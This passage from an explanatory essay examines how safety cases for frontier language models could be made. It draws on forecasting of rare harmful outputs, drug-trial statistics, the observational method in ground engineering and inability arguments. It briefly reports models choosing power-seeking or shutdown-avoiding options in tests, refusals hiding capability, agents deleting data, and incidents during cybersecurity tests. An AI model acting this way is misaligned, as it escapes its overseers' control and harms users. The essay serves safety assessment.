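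Another threshold limits how sharply the loss can curve where training is heading. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the curvature is 150, the factor is −0.5, so the parameters overshoot the bottom but end each step half as far from it. If the curvature is 210, the factor is −1.1, and each overshoot is bigger than the last. The limit on the curvature is 2/η, or 200 in this example.

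In experiments with three network designs that Simon and colleagues describe, the curvature rose to this limit, about 2/η, and then hovered there without training breaking down. Theorists can explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but not why it rises.

These regularities are predictive, and researchers can calculate some of the thresholds beforehand, as engineers do with Euler's formula for buckling. But they concern average error and the stability of training, so researchers can't use them to predict when a model will become able to break into a computer.

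### Learning mechanics and its critics

In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are developing into a proper theory. They call it learning mechanics, after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, and give five kinds of evidence for it.

The first kind of evidence comes from simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly. For example, a deep network without nonlinear functions learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later, and theorists can calculate when it will learn each one. The infinite-width results are the second kind of evidence, and simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws for loss, are the third.

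The fourth is progress in understanding hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and halves the number of steps, a common training method often follows nearly the same path as before. Simon and colleagues compare such rules to the Reynolds number, which helps an engineer predict whether a flow will be turbulent without calculating the flow.

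Their last kind of evidence is behaviour that recurs in very different networks. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Language models and image models also appear to represent their inputs more similarly as they improve, though the finding depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, compares this to magnets and fluids, which behave alike near certain critical points because most microscopic details stop mattering. Shared behaviour would make it easier to apply a theory of one model to another, but it could also make different models fail on the same inputs.

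Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general solvable model of a network that is both deep and nonlinear in the ways real networks are, and that nobody can reliably calculate a scaling law's exponents from the training data. They add that researchers lack an agreed definition of a feature and a theory of what makes natural data learnable. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* also reports finding no satisfying theory of data so far.

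*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Its author says the field has mostly explained facts people already knew, and that engineers report little practical benefit for large language models. The main exception is the rules for scaling learning rates, which the author thinks people could have found by experiment or with toy models. For safety, the more important objection is that the programme doesn't aim to explain what any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one. The author has since become slightly more positive about some of this work.

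Simon and colleagues answer objections of this kind by comparing learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary and hope learning mechanics will eventually give safety research a rigorous foundation. This is a reasonable research plan, but it gives a developer nothing to put in a safety case today. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, which a safety case often needs.

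### What averages leave out

Three numbers determine the pressure of a gas, but nobody knows a small set of numbers that determines what a language model will do. Average loss isn't enough, because Zhao and colleagues trained models whose losses formed a single smooth cluster but whose exam results split into two separate groups. The quantities that stay constant during idealised training don't help either, because they barely restrict what the network can learn.

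A rare behaviour has little effect on the average loss. A fault that raises a model's penalty by 10 on a token makes the model almost rule out the correct word there. If this happens on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. By the scaling law, 10 percent less computation at the AI Act's threshold would raise the loss by about 0.002, or 200 times as much. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice the fault.

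Averaging can still help predict how often harm will occur. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in 10 million and receives a billion unrelated queries a day. It will give about 100 harmful answers a day, and between 80 and 120 on most days. An insurer could price that risk if each answer did limited damage, but a steady rate would not be reassuring if a single answer could help someone start an epidemic. The rate would also stop being steady if someone published a reliable jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), because thousands of people might then send nearly the same query.

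The biggest difference between a model and a gas is that people can choose the model's input. A physicist can ignore the possibility of all the air in a bottle being on one side, because nobody can arrange the molecules that way. An attacker can type any text into a model, try thousands of variations and keep the one that works. Testers who sample ordinary queries may never see a similar input, just as random changes to an image can miss the one direction of change that makes a classifier mislabel it.

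Ordinary materials have this problem to some extent. A reader commenting on *Quick Paper Review* points out that behaving like a gas is a very general property, while fatigue and fracture can depend closely on the particular sample. Inspectors therefore look for the largest cracks in a tank.

### Forecasting the worst of many outputs

The equivalent for a language model is to study the most dangerous queries instead of typical ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to do this with a few hundred test queries (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

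The method works because a model samples its answers, so a query it refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Knowing p is much more informative than knowing a single pass or fail. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used, 1,000 queries without a failure give only about a 9 percent chance that the next 10,000 will also pass. But if testers know p for each of the 1,000 queries, they can see how close the worst ones came to failing.

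Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which

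log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

when ψ is large. Here a is a negative number. They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

Suppose the line puts p at 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 queries and at 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on this formula it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 500, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, for the worst of 100,000. The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in the test, but could still expect someone to find a query that produces them fairly often.

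To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst result. In the main test, p was the probability that the model would give one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. They tested two Claude models and their versions from before fine-tuning.

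The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single forecast. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases.

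Jones and colleagues also tried fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which gives typical queries much more influence. Its forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 250 on average. The gap between this method and the one based on the ten highest scores was far larger when they forecast how many queries would pass a danger level that at most a tiny share reached. The bell curve was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, and the other method by a factor of about 6, so typical queries are evidently a poor guide to the extreme ones.

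Many queries that are each low-risk can also add up to a serious risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86 percent. The method's forecasts of this combined risk were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

A specific sentence is a rough stand-in for useful instructions, since a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. The method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. It also forecast fairly accurately how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power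 or avoiding shutdown. But those forecasts were for multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it carries out a real task.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. A popular service receives billions of queries a day, so a developer with 1,000 test queries would have to extend the line at least a thousand times further than anyone had checked.

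The method can fail even if the test queries are a fair sample. Suppose one real query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works 20 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such query. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and the fitted line would contain no information about the trick. Larger tests and deliberate searches for new tricks reduce this risk. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release. This would help a developer notice if people were getting closer to a harmful answer, but it would help less against an attacker whose new trick works the first time.

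## How are medicines, living organisms and ground works assured when these regularities are weak?

Drug companies can't calculate what a new molecule will do to every patient's liver, and engineers can't calculate exactly how the ground will move when they dig a tunnel. So they start small, watch for early signs of trouble, decide in advance how to respond, and learn from many similar cases. Biologists also plan to release self-spreading organisms in stages, though they may be unable to undo a mistake. Developers of language models can borrow some of these methods, and a few are easier for them than for drug companies. But the evidence is weaker for a product that people attack on purpose and that changes every few months.

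### What a clean drug trial shows

A company tests a new drug on cells and animals, then on people in phases. In phase 1, a few people, often healthy volunteers, take small doses that gradually increase. Phase 2 tests whether the drug helps patients and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. After approval, doctors and the company keep reporting side effects, and the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

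An application for approval typically covers 1,000 to 3,000 people who took part in trials, according to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), guidance from the American drug regulator. Suppose that a side effect occurs in a share p of patients. The chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

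(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Medical statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. If none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it can't rule out 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the drug would injure 500 of the first million people who took it. Much the same calculation applies when software testers see no failures.

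A finding of no harm also depends on how carefully the researchers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were and how long the researchers followed the patients. A six-month trial, for example, cannot detect harm that begins in the second year.

The rule is less useful when the harm also happens to people who never took the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an approved painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the rule would put the rate below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

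Companies also use the rule to state the frequency of side effects that are found only after approval, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. If only 300 people took part in the trials, the rule gives a frequency of 1 in 100, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

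### Liver injury and its warning sign

Severe liver injury is one harm that drug trials can miss. When the FDA published its guidance, such injury had for 50 years been the most common single reason for withdrawing drugs on safety grounds. Most of the drugs withdrawn for this reason had caused death or the need for a transplant in at most 1 in 10,000 patients. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of including no cases. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

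The physical regularities don't help much with these drugs. For most of them, the injury didn't clearly depend on the dose, and animals showed no clear sign of it. The injury seems to depend on something about the individual patient, and in 2009 nobody had found a reliable way to tell which patients were at risk.

Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, which can warn doctors that a drug is harming the liver. But so many drugs cause a mild leak that it is weak evidence that a drug can cause severe injury. Tacrine, for example, raised these enzymes in up to half of patients without causing severe injury. A rise in both the enzymes and bilirubin, a yellow waste product that the liver removes, is a much stronger sign. The liver can remove far more bilirubin than it needs to, so bilirubin builds up only when the drug has damaged a large part of the liver.

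This sign is called Hy's Law, after the physician Hyman Zimmerman. A patient counts as a case if the enzymes exceed three times the normal upper limit, bilirubin exceeds twice its limit, and doctors find no blocked bile flow or other cause. Roughly one such patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. Trials of dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, had two cases among about 1,000 people, which at the one-in-ten rate implies a severe injury for about one patient in 5,000. The FDA did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where patients were already taking it, found fatal liver injuries.

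Looking for this warning sign makes a trial about ten times more informative about severe liver injury. If none of 3,000 patients is a Hy's Law case, the rule of three puts the rate of such cases below 1 in 1,000. If about one in ten such cases becomes severe, the rate of severe injury is below roughly 1 in 10,000. The second figure is less certain because Zimmerman's estimates of the death rate among such patients ranged from 10 to 50 percent.

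Doctors can interpret the sign because they have seen it with many earlier drugs, but someone also has to act on it. Troglitazone's trials had two cases of it among 2,500 people, according to Avigan (2018), yet the drug reached the market and caused severe injuries before its withdrawal.

### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo, with ten minutes between infusions. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that the first severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. By the time the first volunteer could have reported a headache, the staff had started at least five more infusions. Within 16 hours all six men given the drug were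 critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

The dose had looked very cautious. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims reconstructs how the usual method leads to it. Animals had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is equivalent to 16 milligrams per kilogram in humans. The developers then divided this by a safety factor of 160, instead of the customary 10, to reach 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

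But the effect depends on how many of the T cells' receptors the drug occupies, which is roughly

occupancy = C / (C + K),

where C is the concentration of the drug in the blood and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. For a 70 kg man, the trial dose gives a C of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, and K is 1.88, so the drug would occupy about 91 percent of the receptors. At the dose the animals tolerated, the formula gives almost 100 percent. The developers had cut the dose 500-fold and the occupancy by less than a tenth. A safety margin has to be in the quantity that drives the harm, as a margin on pressure is for a steel tank.

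The monkeys were also a poor model for people, much as a model ship with the wrong Froude number is for a real one. Some of the immune cells involved behave differently in monkeys, which *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* says nobody knew in 2006. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, researchers took six years to work out why the earlier tests had not revealed the danger. There may have been a hint, however, because *TGN1412* notes that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, the signalling molecules behind the men's reaction. It also notes that the developers had done too few tests on human cells.

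A British panel led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, investigated the trial and made 22 recommendations, as Day (2006) reports in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. One was to give the first dose of such a drug to a single person and wait for any reaction before treating anyone else (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). This requires almost no extra resources, and in London it would probably have spared five of the six men.

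Regulators also changed how companies choose the first dose. Companies used to start from the highest dose that seemed safe in animals. Sims recommends also estimating the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people. For a drug that stimulates T cells in this way, she suggests a first dose that occupies less than 10 percent of the receptors. For TGN1412 that would be about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, one-hundredth of the dose the men received. If the staff had then roughly tripled the dose at each step, occupancy would have risen from 9 to 23, 50, 75 and 91 percent, and they could have stopped after any step.

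Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), companies should set the starting dose, the dose increases and a maximum exposure before the trial begins. They should make the increases smaller where the effect rises steeply with dose, and consider whether staff could detect harm before it became irreversible. Sims warns that there is no simple formula for these decisions, and that even a trial that starts safely eventually reaches doses that have an effect.

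### Deciding in advance what to do about a moving wall

Steel comes from a mill that tests it, but builders have to use whatever ground is there. Boreholes sample only a tiny part of the ground, and a thin layer of sand they miss can change how fast water drains and how far a wall moves. The engineer Ralph Peck set out a way of working under these conditions in *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969).

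*The Observational Method* (O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, 2026) lists Peck's eight steps. Engineers first explore the site well enough to know its general pattern, then work out the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable ones. They base the design on the probable conditions, choose what to measure, and calculate the expected readings for both cases. Before digging, they choose a response to every significant departure they can foresee. Then they measure, and change the design to suit what they find.

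Suppose that a crew is digging a basement beside an old building that can tolerate 30 mm of movement. The engineers expect 12 mm, or 40 mm in the worst case. If the ground could move 2 mm a day and the crew needs four days to install extra props, the crew has to start by

30 − 2 × 4 = 22 mm,

or a little earlier to allow for errors in measurement. Engineers often mark such limits with traffic lights, where green means carry on, amber means look more closely, and red means carry out the prepared response. The European design code, Eurocode 7, has permitted this method since 2004, on the condition that instruments and analysis are quick enough for the speed at which the ground could change.

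O'Brien and colleagues recommend starting from more cautious assumptions than Peck's most probable ones and relaxing the design as good readings come in. They also warn that the observational method is unsafe where a structure can collapse suddenly. One example is a set of tunnels at Heathrow's Terminal 5, whose unbolted concrete lining could give way suddenly if the surrounding ground stopped squeezing it. The engineers removed that risk with separate works and used the observational method for most of the neighbouring basement. At Limehouse Basin in London, a trial showed that a temporary wall might fail within seven days, too soon to strengthen it.

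The failure in the third example is harder to guard against. Three similar car parks stood near new tunnels at Heathrow. Two had no significant damage, but the third cracked rapidly after only 5 to 10 mm of movement, less than the others had undergone. Nobody had foreseen that the way its columns joined its foundations and first floor would cause this.

### Organisms that spread by themselves

Phased trials limit harm in medicine because a drug affects only the people who take it. They are less effective at limiting harm from living organisms, which can multiply after release. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar cane fields, and the toads spread across much of northern Australia, where nobody has managed to eradicate them.

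A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Biologists hope to use drives to suppress or alter mosquitoes that carry malaria. In the ideal case, carriers always pass on the drive and suffer no disadvantage. A parent can then pass on an ordinary copy of the gene only if both of its copies are ordinary. If mating is random and the share of ordinary copies in the population is p, the share in the next generation is p².

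If the drive starts at 1 percent, p is 0.99. After seven generations p is 0.99¹²⁸, or 28 percent, and after ten it is almost zero. Releasing half as many insects delays this by only about one generation. Real drives spread less perfectly, for instance because resistance evolves, but a biologist can't rely on a small release to have a small effect.

Biologists therefore try to keep early trials physically separate from wild populations. The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommends five phases: preparation, laboratory work, field research, staged release, and surveillance afterwards. It recommends that researchers advance only at set decision points and return to an earlier phase if new findings call for it. The National Academies also concede that gene drives fit poorly with rules based on confinement, because they are meant to spread, and that the changes may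 be irreversible. *Gene Drives*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the question of how to design a field trial that might become a full release. It supports the decision by the parties to the UN biodiversity convention to reject a moratorium and set conditions for field trials instead.

Surveillance is still worthwhile after such a release, because it can show how far the drive has spread and whether to release more. But it can't play the role it plays in medicine, where a regulator can prevent most further harm by stopping sales.

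### What carries over to language models

Some researchers want governments to regulate advanced AI as they regulate medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, under which a regulator would have to approve a frontier model, but recommends a good deal of preparation first. It also notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. These devices are a limited precedent, because a regulator can test a device that looks for tumours in X-rays on that one job, whereas people use a language model for almost anything.

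Developers of neural networks can improve on drug trials most easily in sample size. By the rule of three, 3 million test conversations without a harmful answer would put the rate of harmful answers below 1 in a million with 95% confidence, and a computer can run them without risk to any patient. This bound holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, though, and many users, unlike patients taking a medicine, deliberately look for prompts that produce harmful answers and post them online.

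Language models also change too quickly for experience to build up as it does with medicines. A pill contains the same molecule for decades, so a doctor can learn from a side effect that someone reported ten years ago. Drug regulators are strict about what counts as the same molecule. Dilevalol had its own trials even though it was one form of the molecule in labetalol, an existing drug. Language model providers release new versions within months and sometimes withdraw the old ones. Evidence about an old version is some guide to the next, but fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the evidence was about.

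AI developers have no warning sign as well established as Hy's Law, which doctors could check against decades of drugs that did and didn't injure people. The closest equivalent is probably the elicitation probability that Jones, Tong and colleagues measured, but forecasts based on it are still rough.

A provider could use Peck's method fairly directly for problems that build up. For example, it might expect a filter to flag one conversation in 10,000, and decide before release to go back to the previous version if the rate reaches one in 2,000. Because every conversation passes through its computers, the provider can collect these readings far more completely than a drug company can collect reports from doctors. However, the readings are only as accurate as the filter, and they miss anything users later do with the answers.

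The method fits agents less well because they can fail as suddenly as the Heathrow tunnel lining did. An agent can delete a database in seconds, before anyone reads a chart. The engineers at Heathrow removed the suddenness, and operators can sometimes do the same by holding each payment for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. But an email to a customer can't usefully wait a month, and nobody can take back a password once it is public.

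A provider can easily release an update in stages, but it can also easily skip this step. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and an update has a fault that does harm in one conversation in 10,000, switching everyone over at once would cause about 1,000 harmful conversations on the first day. Giving the update to 1 percent of users first would cause about ten, which may be enough for someone to notice. Drugs are often released in stages by accident, because countries approve them at different times. The FDA turned down several drugs after patients in Europe had suffered liver injuries. A small first group reveals less about attacks, because the most determined attackers may not be in it.

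A provider can also withdraw a model within minutes if it runs only on the provider's own computers, which is faster than any drug recall. If the developer has published the parameters, nobody can withdraw them, because people will have copied the file. Publishing a model is therefore more like releasing a gene drive than selling a medicine, so the developer has to do all the confined testing first.

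## Can a safety case for frontier AI be made without these regularities?

Developers can probably make a sound safety case for a frontier model if the claim is narrow, modest confidence is enough, and much of the argument concerns the safeguards around the model. Nobody has yet shown how to make one for harms so serious that the argument would have to be almost certainly right. Some critics expect better theories to narrow this gap, but at least one thinks no theory of the network itself can do so.

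### Whether a passed test says anything about the next one

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, takes the most negative view. He argues that passing a test shows only that a network can pass that test. Engineers can learn a lot from a few tests of an ordinary device because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with. The tests mainly give them confidence in the theory, which they use to predict the cases they didn't test.

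Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table, and nobody knows where the table came from. If the program gets 120 test questions right, Worden thinks the testers know only that those 120 entries are correct, because their only theory of the program is the table itself. People can trust a pocket calculator because someone has a short description of its method and can prove that the method works for any two numbers. He thinks a neural network is like the table, because a full description of it would list billions of parameters and the only way to predict its output would be to run it.

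This is too pessimistic, even about the table. If the testers drew their 120 questions at random, the rule of three applies without any theory of the program, and they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of the entries are wrong. But they can't be sure that any particular untested entry is right, or that a user who looks for wrong entries won't find one. A safety case often has to cover both situations, so Worden's conclusion holds up better than his argument for it.

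Worden also claims that nobody, not even a superintelligent AI, could build a workable theory of a large network. But a system with a very long description can still have properties that follow a short theory. A full description of the air in a bottle would cover 10²² molecules, but three numbers are enough to calculate its pressure. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Chinchilla would beat Gopher before they trained it. Gao and colleagues worked out how a small model counted brackets and correctly predicted that it would fail on long lists. Researchers have such theories for only a few properties, and mostly not for the dangerous ones, but this doesn't show that a workable theory is impossible.

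Worden's practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. He wants engineers to make the safety argument about the whole system, including an outer part that can veto anything the network does. Steam locomotives were complicated, but they ran on rails, so nobody had to consider what they would do off them. A fixed payment limit restricts an AI agent in a similar way. For many other uses, the outer part would have to predict how people will react to what the network writes. Worden therefore wants it to contain a model of the social world, built with conventional programming methods so that engineers can reason about it. This outer part could easily be harder to build than the network it controls.

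### From something measured to something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, make a more moderate criticism in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They separate what testers measure from what a decision-maker needs to know. For ordinary software, testers might find no errors with a certain kind of thorough test and conclude that the program contains no unreachable code. An accepted theory of that test justifies the inference.

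Testers might find that a language model refused 9,990 of 10,000 harmful requests, but no accepted theory connects that result to the useful claim, that attackers will rarely get a harmful answer. A predictive regularity could provide one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that without it, testers have to rely on methods such as random tests and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which give very low confidence. They don't think more of these tests would be enough, because a critical system may need a failure rate thousands of times lower than an everyday system's.

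One recommended approach is to add a guard, a simpler component that checks what the main one does. This works well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Engineers can protect a nuclear reactor, for example, by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything that happens in the core. For an AI agent, a guard can check the size of a payment much more easily than the meaning of a paragraph.

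Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its surroundings to assembling the safety case. They say that accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that didn't deal with some hazard, and that none has come from a failure in verification, the step where engineers check that the finished system meets its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not properly cover a fault in a single sensor.

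A complete theory of neural networks would help developers verify a model, but it wouldn't help them find hazards they had overlooked. Overlooked hazards cause the accidents in aviation, and they are probably a worse problem for a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know what people will use it for. Nuclear engineers limit the problem by choosing the worst events they consider credible, such as the largest likely tsunami, and designing for those. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be difficult to draw up a similar list for AI.

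### How certain each part has to be

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure how much confidence a narrow safety case deserves. The case's main claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This rests on two smaller claims, that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims and evidence support each of these.

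They worked through a small fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to be right. If each is right with probability c, independently of the others, the whole fragment is right with probability c⁷. For 95 percent confidence in the fragment,

c = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.993.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each component and doesn't assume they are independent. If total doubt is limited to 5 percent, each component can have about 0.7 percent, which is nearly the same answer as before. If the developers were only 90 percent sure of each component, the first method would give 48 percent confidence in the fragment and the second would give 30 percent. To stay within the same 5 percent limit, a case with 70 components would need about 99.93 percent confidence in each.

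Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would find such figures very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. Someone who is justified in being 99.3 percent confident should be wrong about once in 140 similar judgements, and nobody has a record of 140 similar judgements about frontier models. An engineer assessing the wall of a steel tank, by contrast, can rely on measurements of many samples of the same steel.

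One study replaced the human experts in a standard forecasting procedure with language models to make the estimates less subjective. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning behind each number. But a repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate. Language models also often share errors, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement among independent experts would.

They also suggest supporting one claim with several different arguments, although two arguments that use the same test results could easily be wrong together. Another option is to weaken the claim, for example from "no cyber risk" to "at most a 1 percent chance of damage above a stated sum". Developers can defend the weaker claim with more confidence, but someone has to decide whether a 1 percent chance is acceptable.

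The exercise is most useful for finding the important doubts. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for flaws in the argument, and they give a method for deciding which to investigate first. A developer who follows this method would still lack the missing theories, but would know where the argument needs them.

### "The model can't do it"

Barrett and colleagues chose an inability argument, which says that a model can't cause harm Y because it can't do X. Developers like this argument because it doesn't rely on the model's intentions or safeguards. Suppose X is breaking into a company's computer network. Testers let a model make 300 attempts on practice networks, and it fails every time. The developer still needs several more claims to conclude that the model can't cause the harm.

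One claim is that the model would also fail with prompts that the testers didn't try. This relies on continuity, but a language model's answers can change when the wording changes slightly. Attackers can also keep trying. If testers make 300 attempts and all fail, then by the rule of three they can be 95 percent confident that attempts like theirs succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But at a success rate of 1 percent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the success rate would have to be about 1 in 6,000, and testers would need about 18,000 attempts without a success to show that with the same confidence. However many attempts the attacker makes, testers would need about 60 times as many to meet this standard, and they would have to be as skilled as the attacker.

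Testers can learn more from each attempt by measuring how close the model came to succeeding. The method of Jones, Tong and colleagues does this for harmful answers, although its forecasts are rough. For long attacks, testers can record how many stages the model completed. A model that always fails at the first of ten stages is more reassuring than one that often reaches the ninth.

The developer also has to claim that a model that fails on practice networks will fail on real ones. A practice network is a kind of scale model, and nobody has an equivalent of the Froude number to show which features have to match. Making the practice tasks easier than real attacks isn't a reliable safeguard, because a model that fails an easy task may still pass a harder one. In METR's tests, AI agents sometimes fail very easy tasks and pass harder ones. A real attacker may also do the parts of an attack that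 the model is bad at.

The best evidence for this step would probably come from experiments in which people attempt realistic tasks with and without the model's help. Developers could also check whether earlier models' scores on practice tasks predicted what people later managed to do with those models. If the scores predicted this poorly, they deserve little weight when assessing a new model.

A safety case may also claim that the model will still be unable to do a dangerous task after someone gives it new tools or trains it further. A tank's strength changes gradually in service, but a better harness can raise a model's score at once, as GPT-6 Astra's puzzle results showed. Developers can test the claim by training a copy on the task, giving it the best tools available, and seeing how far its score rises. If the copy still falls well short of doing the task, they have something like a safety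 margin. They should also test a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals can make a capable model look incapable. They can keep the parameters private and decide beforehand which changes would require a new safety case.

Finally, the developer has to claim that a model that can't do X can't cause Y in some other way. For example, no number of failed attempts at known attacks can establish that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. An agent can also cause harm by accident, such as by deleting the wrong files on a network it wouldn't know how to break into. The relevant evidence is a wide search for other routes by people who don't work for the developer, and records of real incidents.

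Inability arguments therefore work best for models that are far from the dangerous ability. They get weaker as models improve, and at some point the first premise becomes false.

### What developers claimed in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows this change happening. Anthropic accepts that the model has abilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, so it relies on safeguards for those. It still uses an inability argument for new weapons, on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for such weapons. Anthropic also saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new ways of attacking computers.

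The part about new weapons depends on continuity between models as well as on tests of Opus 5.5 itself. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". A later assessment that relies on that judgement is subject to the same uncertainty.

Anthropic has reasoned in the same way about misalignment, when a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Its assessment of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a section on "continuity with past models". Similar models probably behave similarly, so this is reasonable evidence. But small differences add up. If each model were 10 percent more capable than the one before, the tenth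 successor would be 2.6 times as capable as the original.

In September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low", saying that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company was right to revise the rating, but the revision suggests that "very low" had been too confident.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its reasoning about misalignment in eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company doesn't know about. Four smaller claims support it, each worded only in terms of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.

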